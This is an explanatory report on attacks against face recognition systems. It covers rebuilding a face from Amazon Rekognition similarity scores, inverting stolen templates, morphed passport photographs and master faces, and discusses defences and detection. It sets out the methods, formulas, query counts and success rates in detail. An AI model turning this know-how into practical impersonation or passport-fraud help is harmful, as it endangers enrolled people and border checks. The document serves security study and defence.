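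## Amazon Rekognition: rebuilding a face from similarity scores

An impersonator trying to match a victim's embedding normally needs a photograph of the victim. In August 2026, Changjin Kim, Seunghun Paik, Dongsoo Kim and Jae Hong Seo of Hanyang University in Seoul showed in *Breaking High Confidence* that similarity scores can replace the photograph. They had Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face comparison service, compare an enrolled face with 100 computer-generated ones, then calculated a new picture from the 100 scores. Rekognition usually accepted this picture as the enrolled person, even at a very strict threshold.

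### What the service returns

*Rekognition face matching*, by Amazon's cloud business AWS, says that a collection of enrolled faces holds only "face vectors", which this report calls templates. The service returns a confidence score from 0 to 100, but Amazon does not publish the formula. The default threshold is 80, but AWS recommends 99 where highly accurate matches are important. One of its examples is a login that combines an employee badge with a face match at 99, without human review.

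The simulated attacker could submit pictures and read the scores, but knew nothing about the network, the threshold or the enrolled person. Earlier attackers with the same access used trial and error, changing a picture slightly and keeping the changes that raised the score. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) recovered recognisable faces from scores alone, but needed about 50,000 queries. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) still needed about 20,000. This many queries cost money, and a service can detect a long series of pictures that each differ slightly from the last.

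*Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaced trial and error with 100 pictures chosen in advance. The attack fooled Rekognition more than 20% of the time, but it almost never worked at a threshold of 99. The 2026 attack uses the same approach and fixes its weaknesses.

### A score is a projection

Every template has length one, so the cosine similarity between a query with embedding *x* and a hidden template *y* is simply

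$$s = x\cdot y$$

Geometrically, *s* is the length of the projection of *y* onto the direction of *x*. Each score therefore gives the attacker one measurement of the hidden template.

Suppose templates had only three numbers and the hidden template was (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). An attacker who submits a face with the embedding (1, 0, 0) gets a score of 0.6, which is the first number. Faces with the embeddings (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) score 0.64 and 0.48, which are the other two, so three scores reveal the whole template.

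If the attacker stops after learning the first two numbers, he can set the third to zero and scale the result to length one, which gives (0.68, 0.73, 0). The cosine between this estimate and the true template is 0.88, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept it.

The same rule works in any number of dimensions, as long as the query embeddings are at right angles to each other:

$$\hat y=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad \cos(\hat y,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

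If a template has 512 numbers, 512 suitable queries are enough to recover the whole template. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) tested this on 300 people and two networks. All the recovered templates were close enough to pass authentication. Guessing by trial and error was still much less accurate after 4,000 attempts.

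### Why 100 scores can be enough

The squares of a template's 512 numbers add up to 1. If templates were spread evenly over the sphere, each square would average 1/512, and 100 queries would capture 100/512 of the total. The typical cosine between the estimate and the truth would then be about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{512}}\approx 0.44$$

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that an attacker needs at least *d*τ² queries to reach a threshold τ when templates have *d* numbers. At a threshold of 0.34, which is about as strict as many research systems get, 60 queries would be enough. The four networks in the 2026 study would require roughly 140 to 160, because their estimated thresholds were 0.52 to 0.55 at an FMR of one in a million.

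Real templates vary much more along some directions of the embedding space than along others, so an attacker can concentrate his queries on the directions with the most variation. In the toy example, if almost everyone's third number were close to zero, he would lose little by leaving it out. The researchers found the 100 most useful directions by applying principal component analysis, a standard method for finding where a set of points varies most, to a large public collection of faces. They then generated a face for each direction.

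They also measured how much each imperfection had weakened the 2024 attack. The table gives the average cosine between the hidden template and the attacker's result.

| Conditions of the test | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| The 2024 attack on an unknown network | 0.33 |
| Same attack, but the attacker has the network | 0.46 |
| He can also turn any template into a picture perfectly | 0.53 |
| He also queries along the 100 most useful directions | 0.64 |

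In the last, idealised test, more than 97% of the estimates passed the threshold for an FMR of one in a million. The 100 directions make up a fifth of the dimensions but captured about two fifths of the total squared length. Even the 2024 queries, chosen only to be at right angles to each other, did better than 0.44, probably because they were pictures of faces, so they already pointed towards the parts of the space that faces occupy.

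### Separate networks, nearly the same geometry

The calculation needs the embeddings of the query faces. The attacker cannot see the embeddings that Amazon's network produces, so he uses those from his own network. These are still useful because separately trained face networks mostly rate the same pairs of people as similar.

Two maps of the same country can illustrate this, with one of them turned on its side. The coordinates of every town differ, but the distances between towns are the same. Someone who learns how far a hidden town lies from enough known towns can mark it on either map. In the same way, if Amazon's embeddings were the attacker's embeddings after a rotation *R*, every score would stay the same:

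$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x\cdot y$$

He could then work out the victim's position entirely in his own network's coordinates.

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, tested how close real networks come to this ideal. They compared embeddings across ten face networks that differed in training data, design or training method. When both embeddings came from the same network, the networks accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average at an FMR of 1 in 100. When they rotated one network's embeddings to fit another's, the rate was 91%, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 95%. They fitted the maps on nearly 12,000 images, though a few hundred were enough for many pairs of networks.

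McNeely-White and colleagues conclude that the task shapes the embedding space more than the network's design does. The face networks agreed even on people none of them had seen in training, and several had learned from different collections. This is more surprising than agreement between classifiers trained on the same labels, which training pushes towards the same answers. But an FMR of 1 in 100 is a loose test, and the agreement weakened at stricter settings, especially between strong and weak networks. An attack on a system with an FMR of one in a million has to deal with the remaining differences between networks.

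The 2026 attack does so by measuring them. The researchers had Rekognition compare the 100 query faces with each other, which takes 4,950 comparisons. They put the results in a table *S* and estimated the template as

$$\hat y=A^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}s$$

where the rows of *A* are the query faces' embeddings in the attacker's network and *s* is the list of the victim's scores. If the target network also placed the query faces at right angles, *S* would change nothing and the formula would reduce to the simple sum above. The comparisons in *S* do not involve the victim, so an attacker makes them once and reuses them. The figure of 100 queries counts only comparisons with the victim, for which the researchers put Amazon's fees at about ten cents per person.

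A separate network then turns the estimated template into a picture.

### Results at strict thresholds

The researchers enrolled 3,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the main test collection. They reran the 2024 attack against the current version of Rekognition, then added their improvements. The table shows how often the service accepted the rebuilt face.

| Attack on LFW faces | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
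|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, repeated | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| With the correction for differences between networks | 70.89% | 48.98% | 2.83% |
| With better-chosen queries | 99.60% | 97.37% | 46.68% |
| With both | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With both and a new network for rebuilding faces | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

At a threshold of 99, the complete attack succeeded for 95.24% of the faces in CFP-FP, which pairs frontal and profile views, and for 96.87% in AgeDB, which pairs photographs of the same person at different ages. At thresholds of 80 and 90, about 60 queries were nearly always enough. The choice of queries made the largest difference at 99, as the geometry would suggest, because a strict threshold leaves little room for error in the directions an attacker has not measured.

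The researchers also attacked open models, whose thresholds they could set. At an FMR of one in a million, they succeeded for 32.63% to 89.27% of LFW faces when they treated the target model as unknown, and for 76.83% when they attacked their own network, which they knew fully. Two of the unknown networks were easier to attack than the known one because their templates are more concentrated along the 100 measured directions, which outweighed the differences between the networks. Correcting for those differences, which had helped so much against Rekognition, did little here and sometimes made the attack slightly worse.

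The hardest model to attack was a transformer, but on AgeDB it accepted 50.33% of the rebuilt faces and only 32.03% of genuine pairs. The attacker's picture is built to match the enrolled photograph, while the owner's new picture may have been taken many years after it. A threshold strict enough to keep out chance impostors can therefore reject the owner more often than this attacker.

The thresholds for an FMR of 1 in a million are uncertain. The researchers estimated them from samples of 4,096 people, which form about 8.4 million pairs, so each threshold depends on the eight or so highest-scoring pairs of supposed strangers. For the transformer, the threshold rises by about 0.055 when the FMR falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, then jumps by 0.22 when it falls to 1 in a million. A few people filed under two names could produce such a jump. If that is the cause, the true threshold is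 lower and the attack is stronger than reported. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the attack succeeded against the transformer for 99.63% of LFW faces. The Rekognition results use Amazon's own thresholds, so they avoid this problem.

### Limits of the test

The researchers enrolled the test faces themselves and submitted the rebuilt ones as files. They did not show a camera a picture, go through a liveness check or attack a system in use. Printing a picture or displaying it on a screen also changes it, though not always enough to prevent a match. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (Bassit, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that presented rebuilt faces to a camera on paper and on a tablet. About 85% of them fooled a recognition system with a strict threshold.

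The rebuilt faces often did not look like the victims, because the attack is designed only to match the embedding. The images were 128 by 128 pixels. A different network produced sharper images of 512 by 512 pixels, but success at threshold 99 fell to 53.92%. A bank employee who compared a rebuilt face with the customer's passport photograph would probably notice the difference, but no employee makes that comparison in the badge login that Amazon describes.

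Access to the scores is a greater obstacle. Someone at a login screen usually learns only whether he got in, and a phone that asks for the passcode after five failures won't allow 100 attempts. An attacker needs either a service that shows users its scores and allows many attempts on one account, or a position inside the company that receives the scores. The 92.8% figure applies only to an attacker who can obtain 100 scores.

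Kim and colleagues also used 100 scores in their 2025 attack, but they started from a photograph and generated a face that Rekognition would still match to it despite a difference such as gender. They tested this on dating apps by generating such faces from their own selfies, uploading them as profile pictures and then taking the apps' live face checks as themselves. Bumble and Badoo gave the profiles verification badges, and the attack partly worked on Tinder. A liveness check could not prevent this, because the person in front of the camera was real and the fake face was in the reference picture.

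### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

The last step of the Rekognition attack, which turns a template into a picture, also works for a thief who has copied templates from a database. This is called template inversion, and it doesn't require similarity scores because the thief already has the templates that the scores would be used to recover.

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, were the first to study it systematically for modern face networks. Their thief has the template and can run the recognition software, perhaps because he bought a copy, but cannot look inside it. He runs the software on public photographs of other people, which gives him many pairs of a picture *x* and its template *f*(*x*). He then trains a second network *g* to go backwards:

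$$\min_{g}\ \sum_x \mathrm{loss}\big(x,\ g(f(x))\big)$$

Here the loss measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original. Once *g* works on strangers, he gives it the stolen template.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, 95.20% of the rebuilt LFW faces matched the photograph behind the template. This rate applies when a thief attacks the system he stole the template from. Only 58.05% matched another photograph of the same person, which is closer to the risk for other services, where the victim enrolled with a different picture. On a second collection, the rates were 73.76% and 38.39%.

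Many later methods also compare the template of the rebuilt picture with the original template during training, so that *g* learns to preserve the features the recogniser uses. The 2026 Rekognition attack used a network trained this way. In the paper's tests, it reproduced templates more faithfully than a version of Mai and colleagues' design, scoring 0.98 instead of 0.88. This accounts for the rise from 56% to over 90% at threshold 99.

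Other researchers connect templates to existing image generators, which can already produce convincing faces. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) found that more accurate recognition networks were also more vulnerable to inversion. This is expected, since a template that separates people better also holds more information about each of them. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes that the thief can only query the recogniser and may train on synthetic faces instead of photographs.

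Rahimi and colleagues measured how far a rebuilt face can travel. They rebuilt faces from recovered templates and tried them against the same photograph or another one, and on the same network or another one. These are the success rates at an FMR of 1 in 1,000:

| Where the rebuilt face is used | From ArcFace templates | From FaceNet templates |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, same photograph | 99% | 100% |
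| Same network, different photograph | 77% | 95% |
| Different network, same photograph | 69% | 49% |
| Different network, different photograph | 55% | 34% |

In the bottom row, a third to a half of the victims would be exposed at a service that shares neither software nor photographs with the one that leaked. That is hundreds of times the rate for a random stranger. The threshold is fairly loose, and a stricter one would lower these figures.

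Two methods from 2026 address practical difficulties for a thief. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) is designed to rebuild faces that both people and software recognize as the victim's. It draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth with separate networks, then adds the skin and the rest of the picture. In a survey, 85% of participants judged its faces more similar to the originals than those of competing methods. The method also raised the acceptance rate on other photographs of the victim by 25.3%.

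The other difficulty is that a thief may not know which network produced the templates he stole. An inversion network trained on one network's templates usually produces the wrong person from another's. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) sorted the common face networks into five families by how their templates are distributed. They trained a specialist network for each family, and another network that estimates which family a template belongs to and weights the specialists accordingly. On seven kinds of template not seen in training, the system raised the acceptance rate by 40% on average over earlier methods. Companies therefore gain less protection than before from keeping the make of their recognition software secret.

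### What a score means in an ordinary classifier

Ordinary image classifiers also leak information through their scores. An attacker who alters a picture to raise an animal classifier's panda score may learn which visual features the network uses to recognize pandas. Those features describe a category, which is the same for every user.

Each score from a face authenticator reveals something about one enrolled person. An attacker can combine the scores because they all measure the same 512 numbers. A password check reveals far less, because it rejects a near miss in the same way as a wild guess.

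The distinction is less clear for a classifier in which every class is a person, like the ten-person network that Sharif and colleagues attacked with printed glasses, because a picture rebuilt from one class can reveal an individual. Some inversion methods now used on face templates began with such closed-set classifiers. But attacking one exposes only the people on its fixed list, whereas a face authenticator puts each new customer at risk.

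Embeddings appear to reveal so much about a face because the networks that produce them are trained to identify people. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examined four general image networks, trained instead to match pictures with text, recognise visual content or find copied images. Several inversion methods, including the one behind the 2024 score attack, failed to recover usable faces from their embeddings. The researchers, who work for the identity verification company Persona, caution that failed attacks do not prove privacy. These networks are also poor at telling strangers apart, so they could not replace the recogniser in a face authenticator.

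### Hiding scores and changing the geometry

The simplest defence is to return only "accepted" or "rejected". This stops an outsider from using the Rekognition attack, though the developers who run the service can still read the raw scores. Bassit and colleagues studied such an insider in systems that keep templates encrypted even while comparing them. The service provider cannot read the templates, but it decrypts the scores to apply the threshold. By adding synthetic users and collecting between 50 and 192 scores, it could recover a template well enough to pass strict thresholds.

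Making scores less precise is a weaker measure. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) found that rounding the scores did not stop a trial-and-error attack. Adding random noise would hinder the attacker more, but it would also make the service less accurate for customers.

Even yes-or-no answers leak. The templates that a system accepts form a ball around the hidden template *y*, with a radius set by the threshold. Rahimi and colleagues find one accepted point by chance, then search outwards from it in random directions until the answer changes from yes to no. Each change marks a point *q* on the surface of the ball. All such points are equally far from *y*, so any two of them satisfy

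$$2(q_i-q_j)\cdot y=\lVert q_i\rVert^2-\lVert q_j\rVert^2$$

The equations no longer contain the radius, and 513 surface points give enough of them to solve for *y*. The attack took about 10,400 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 100 and 11,300 at 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of them were used to locate the surface. At an FMR of 1 in a million, finding the first accepted point would take about a million attempts, so a strict threshold protects against this attack much more than against one that uses scores. The attacker must also be able to submit embeddings directly, which an ordinary user with a camera cannot do. A limit on attempts stops the attacker in either case.

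Other defences change the network so that its scores are less useful to an attacker. One trains the network to spread templates more evenly, which reduces the benefit of choosing the best 100 directions. The Hanyang researchers attacked a network trained this way and succeeded for 41.33% of LFW faces at an FMR of one in a million, compared with 89.27% and 84.93% for two ordinary networks of the same design. A perfectly even spread would still not be safe at every threshold, since by the *d*τ² rule 47 queries are enough at a threshold of 0.30.

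A network can also arrange people differently from the public networks an attacker practises on. In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a prototype from scratch for a higher threshold, because raising the threshold of a finished network makes it reject too many owners. Training this way changes how the network arranges people as well as how many queries an attack needs. Against a network of this kind, the 2026 attack succeeded only 0.13% of the time.

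That is by far the best result of any defence tested, but the attackers kept using their ordinary substitute network. The protection may depend on how unusual the target's geometry is. If many companies adopted the same training method, an attacker could train a substitute with it too, and nobody has yet reported how well the defence would work against such an attack.

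## Morphed passport photos: one enrolled picture that matches two people

In a morphing attack, two people blend their portraits into a single picture, called a morph, and one of them puts it on a passport that both can use. The morph then serves as the reference picture, whereas an impostor who wears printed glasses or submits a rebuilt face has to match a picture of somebody else.

### From a fairy tale to a real passport

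*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with a story. A wanted criminal sees an advertisement for cheap flights, but his passport would get him arrested, so he calls a good friend. *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) describes what the two can do. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport with a morph of both their faces. If the photo looks enough like the friend, the officer issues the passport, and the criminal travels on it.

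According to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo*, artists had already tried something similar in 2010, when twelve members of the Czech group Ztohoven merged their identity photographs and lived as one another. The state took eight years to cancel a marriage that took place during the project.

In 2018 a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a government office in Berlin. Her photograph was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. She received the passport and said that officials never mentioned fraud. The interior ministry replied that a single case did not undermine the integrity of German passports. The stunt tested only the passport office, so it did not show that a border gate would have matched the photograph to both women.

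Criminals use the method too. Slovenian police reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 cases, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A professional service had supplied Albanians with Slovenian passports so that they could travel to Canada. Science Norway reports that border inspectors have found over 1,000 morphed passports around Europe. Nobody knows how many they missed, because someone who gets through with a morphed passport looks like any other traveler.

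### Why nothing looks wrong at the border

The passport is genuine. The state printed it and signed the data on its chip, so it passes every optical and electronic check. The traveller shows his own live face to the camera, so a liveness check has nothing to find. The matcher also works as designed. It compares the live picture with the reference *m* and accepts both people, because

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_A),f(m)\big)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_B),f(m)\big)\ge\tau$$

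where *x_A* and *x_B* are unaltered live pictures of the applicant and his accomplice. Printed glasses change the live picture, and so does a fraudster who edits his selfie to match a stolen document. A morph changes only the reference, and it does so once, months or years before anyone uses it.

The two people in the morph need to deceive only the official who accepts the photograph. Ferrara and Franco therefore require a successful morph to look like the applicant, with no visible flaws, and to match both people in software.

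### How many people fit into one picture

A single picture can match two people who look nothing alike because of the geometry of embeddings. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by about 1/√512, or 0.04. Face embeddings are not random, but training pushes different people's embeddings apart, and the similarity between two unrelated faces is usually also close to zero.

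Suppose *k* people have embeddings *e*₁ to *e_k*, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. The fairest compromise between them is their average, scaled back to length one:

$$m=\frac{e_1+\dots+e_k}{\lVert e_1+\dots+e_k\rVert}$$

By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum has length √*k*. Its dot product with any one person's embedding is 1, because that person contributes 1 and everyone else contributes 0. The similarity between the ideal blend and each person is therefore

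$$\cos(m,e_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

| People blended | Ideal similarity with each | Angle to each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.58 | 55° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60° |

The study that rebuilt faces from similarity scores used four open networks with thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55, set to accept only one pair of strangers in a million. Even at those strict settings, an ideal reference could match two or three unrelated people, though a fourth would fall just short of the threshold.

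This limit applies however the faces are blended. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² unrelated people can match the same reference at threshold τ. At the threshold of 0.288 that suited one network with cropped faces, the limit is twelve people.

People who resemble each other can do better. If every pair in the group has similarity *s*, the ideal blend reaches

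$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)s}{k}}$$

If *s* were 0.1, four people would reach 0.57 and could share a reference. For two people at an angle θ, the formula reduces to cos(θ/2), because the best position is halfway between them. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, call a picture whose embedding lies at that midpoint the worst-case morph, since no other picture is as close to both people.

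The two faces also don't have to be blended equally. For two unrelated people, the squares of the two similarities can add up to 1, so a reference that just reaches 0.52 with the criminal can still score 0.85 with his friend. This helps the attackers, because only the friend has to appear before the official.

### Why real morphs fall short

The calculation compares the blend with the photographs used to make it, but a border camera takes a new one. In ArcFace's training, a typical image ended up about 30 degrees from the centre for its person. If two photographs of one person are each 30 degrees from that centre in unrelated directions, their similarity is cos² 30°, or 0.75. An ideal blend of two people then scores about 0.75/√2, or 0.53, against a new photograph of either of them, and a blend of three scores about 0.43. These figures are rough because the 30 degrees comes from training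 images, but they suggest that at a strict threshold a blend of two people would be borderline and a blend of three would usually fail.

Making a picture with the right embedding is another difficulty. The traditional method marks corresponding points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and bends both portraits until the points coincide. It then averages the colours at each position *p*:

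$$I_\alpha(p)=(1-\alpha)\,I_0\big(w_0(p)\big)+\alpha\,I_1\big(w_1(p)\big)$$

Here *I*₀ and *I*₁ are the portraits, *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the functions that warp them, and α is the weight of the second person. The formula averages pixels, but a neural network does not turn an average of pixels into an average of embeddings. The morph's embedding therefore lies somewhere between those of the two people, but rarely at the midpoint.

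Kelly and colleagues aimed for the midpoint directly. They trained a network to produce pictures that looked like only one of two people but had embeddings halfway between the two people's embeddings, as computed by a small recogniser called MobileFaceNet. They chose 506 pairs of similar-looking people, made morphs by several methods and counted how often recognisers matched a morph to both people. Each recogniser's threshold kept its false match rate (FMR) below 1 in 1,000.

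| What the recogniser compared | MobileFaceNet | VGG16 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of pixels | 97.3% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| Morph from an image generator | 96.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Picture aimed at MobileFaceNet's midpoint | 100% | 33.6% | 47.9% |
| The same, refined for each pair | 100% | 43.1% | 61.1% |
| Each recogniser's own exact midpoint, without a picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row confirms the theory for these pairs, and the middle rows show that attackers can nearly reach the limit if they have the network. Such a picture is also harder for an official to catch, because it looks like the applicant alone. On the other two recognisers, however, these pictures did worse than simple pixel blends, because they had been fitted to the details of one network. An ordinary blend contains visible features of both faces, which any recogniser can use. The pairs were lookalikes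 and the thresholds fairly loose, so these rates would be lower for random pairs at a strict setting.

### Why accurate matchers accept morphs

In 2020 NIST found that face recognition algorithms that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were generally more likely to accept a morph, as Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials' trustworthiness a growing problem* reports. The algorithms most likely to reject a morph were also the most likely to reject a genuine match. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a May 2026 update from Mei Ngan, who runs NIST's tests. Over seven years, five leading developers had markedly reduced how often their algorithms missed a genuine match, but the algorithms had become little or no better at resisting morphs.

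A better network can be easier to fool with a morph, largely because engineers set the threshold just above the scores of nearly all strangers. A better network gives strangers lower scores, so the threshold falls too, and it gives genuine pairs higher scores. A morph contains half of each person, so it scores far above the strangers. A network that is good at recognizing a face in a bad or old photograph is also good at recognizing it in a blend. A weak network may reject the same morph only because it gives everyone low scores.

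*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) argues that a sufficiently effective recogniser would not be vulnerable. The geometry supports this in principle. If genuine pairs always scored above 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would accept them and reject every blend of unrelated faces. With genuine pairs averaging 0.75, the same threshold would reject most honest travellers. Lookalikes require an even higher threshold, because the midpoint between two faces with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.81 with each. Ngan hopes that morphing "may naturally go away" if developers learn to tell twins apart, but leading algorithms still accept over 99% of identical twins as the same person.

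### Looking for traces in a single picture

If the matcher can't reject morphs, separate software may be able to detect them. A passport office often has only the submitted photograph, so it needs a single-image detector, which looks for traces of blending such as doubled edges around the iris, odd skin texture or impossible anatomy.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that early morph detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to raise a false alarm on 1 genuine photograph in 100. One algorithm from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of the morphs in a particular set, but the university's own techniques had produced them. Printing and scanning the same pictures raised its miss rate by 49%. Most of the other algorithms flagged nearly every scanned picture as a morph, including genuine photographs. Printing hides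 the small flaws that detectors look for, and many countries still accept paper photographs.

Detectors have improved, but they still do much worse on morphs made with unfamiliar software. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs, with 1 false alarm in 100, if they had trained on examples from the software that made them. On morphs from unfamiliar software, accuracy could fall to well below 40%. The lower figure is the better guide to a careful attack, because an attacker can choose his software after the detector has been trained. NIST keeps adding new kinds of morph to its tests, most recently two made with diffusion models, the technique behind many current image generators.

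### Comparing with a trusted picture

Differential detectors use both the passport photograph and the live picture taken at the border gate. They usually build on face recognition networks and check whether the passport photograph contains somebody besides the traveller. This check depends less on how the attacker made the morph. In NIST's 2025 figures, the best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs across public and undisclosed morphing software. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading detector that would catch about 72% of morphs with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100.

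*Face Re-morphing* (2026) tests for a morph by blending the passport photograph with the live picture and measuring how the similarity to the traveller changes. A genuine passport photograph already closely resembles the live picture, so the change should be small. If the photograph is a morph, it contains only part of the traveller's identity, and adding his full face makes the blend more like him. Other researchers work on demorphing, which tries to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the two pictures. This could help investigators identify the accomplice as well as detect the morph.

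Age can confuse such comparisons because a genuine photograph taken ten years ago may also differ considerably from the traveller's current face. Adding the live picture then shifts the old one towards his current face too.

False alarms are the greater practical obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1 million travellers passing through an airport's gates carry morphs. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1 in 100 genuine photos would flag 72 impostors and almost 10,000 honest people, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, ranks detectors at a stricter false-alarm rate of 3 in 1,000, which would still stop about 3,000 honest travellers. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

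### What NIST advises, and what people can see

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, advise agencies to set a morph detector's threshold according to their risk and the number of cases their staff can review. A passport office that expects few morphs might choose a high threshold, so that its staff can review each day's alarms. A remote enrolment service might choose a low threshold and send flagged applicants to an office, provided they can get there.

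A morph detector at a border gate adds false rejections. The guidance describes a compromise in which the operator could loosen the face matcher slightly to keep the queue moving. It acknowledges that this may let in more impostors. Based on the geometry, these would probably include the undetected morphs. A gate could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person.

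An alarm is only the start of an investigation. The guidance suggests that officers look for moles, scars or ear shapes that differ between the passport and the traveller, and read the data stored with a digital photograph. If the passport also holds fingerprints or an iris image, officers can check those against the traveller's, since officials usually collect them in person. They can also take a new, high-quality photograph and compare it with the one in the passport. If the passport is recent and the similarity score is far below the usual range for two photographs of the same person, that may be evidence of a morph.

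A passport office with a database of earlier applicants can search it for the submitted face. A genuine renewal should return the applicant's old photographs with very high scores. A morph may return two different people, both with scores that are high but lower than those of a normal match. Many passport offices already have a system that can run this search, although how well it works depends heavily on the matching algorithm.

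Human examiners can't be relied on to catch morphs. People are surprisingly poor at matching a stranger to a picture, even though they recognise friends in very different photographs. A morph of two film stars looks wrong at once, but a morph of two unknown people looks like a third person. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented a test of this at the May 2026 workshop, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs improved the result by only 10 percent.

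Robertson also cited studies in which people who check faces for a living did no better than the public. He recommends selecting staff with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces, called super-recognisers, rather than training everyone. The Norwegian ID Centre trains government examiners in morph detection. This may help more than a warning, but the small effect in Robertson's study is a reason to test such courses before relying on them.

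### Taking the photograph at the office

The issuing office could keep out the morphs that all these checks are meant to catch. If an official takes the photograph, the applicant has no chance to submit a blend. Ngan and Grother call preventing morphs from entering the system one of the most effective defences, and Ferrara and Franco say that such live enrolment would certainly be the most effective solution.

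The main drawback of taking photos in front of an official is that every applicant has to travel. Ngan and Grother suggest also allowing certified photographers in town halls or post offices, where trained and vetted staff would send the pictures straight to the issuing agency. An unattended photo booth can also work if it protects its data, blocks file uploads, and checks for liveness, since an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph. A secure phone app needs protection against displayed fakes and false camera feeds. NIST regards these unattended options as less trustworthy than capture in front of an official.

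Under the new German rules described in the Federal Government's *Effectively preventing manipulation*, applicants can no longer bring a paper photograph. Either a private photographer sends a digital file to the authority, or the authority takes the picture on its premises. This would have stopped the Peng! activist from handing over her own print, but security now depends partly on photographers, and a dishonest one could still send a morph.

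Live enrolment also does nothing about passports already in circulation, and border gates have to accept passports from countries that haven't adopted it. Ferrara and Franco think it very unlikely that every country will. Even countries that have adopted live enrolment will therefore need to detect morphs at their borders for years.

### Master faces

Unlike a morph, which matches two people who have chosen to cooperate, a master face is supposed to match many strangers. The attacker needs no information about them and tries the face on one account after another, or tries several such faces on the same account.

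Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched for the picture *x* that matches as many people in a collection *D* as possible:

$$\max_x\ \#\{\,r\in D:\ \mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(r))\ge\tau\,\}$$

Their program generated artificial faces, counted how many people each one matched and used the best as a starting point for the next round. A second network learned to predict which candidates were worth testing. After finding one master face, the program removed everyone that face matched and searched again among the rest.

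The tests used three recognisers: FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. Nine faces together matched 40% to 60% of the people in the LFW test collection, and in some cases a single face matched more than 20%. FaceNet and SphereFace had a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, so nine ordinary strangers would together match less than 1% of the collection.

Such coverage is possible only if the network places many people's embeddings close together. The formula for blending *k* people implies that a very large group can share one face only if the average similarity among its members is at least about τ². At a threshold of 0.3, that minimum is 0.09, which a cluster of people of similar age, sex and origin might reach on a mediocre network. At 0.52 it is 0.27, far above the near-zero similarity of unrelated faces on a good network. Dlib's embeddings were so crowded that nine points in its embedding space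 were close enough to match almost 92% of the collection. But when those points were turned into pictures, Dlib recognised only two of the nine as faces, and the best one matched about 2% of people.

The nine-face result is also limited because the researchers searched for the faces and measured their coverage on the same 5,749 people, everyone in LFW. It therefore shows how well the faces fit a known collection, while a real attacker would target accounts that played no part in the search. A later extension, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), added newer recognisers, a more racially diverse collection and faces designed to match 2D and 3D systems together.

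Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) disputed the threat from master faces in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks and Its Relation to the Capacity of Face Representations*. They used six modern recognisers and much larger test collections, and tried master faces on networks other than the ones used to create them. On those networks, master faces did about as well as ordinary strangers who make no effort to impersonate anyone. They concluded that master faces are useful for studying recognisers but not a threat to them.

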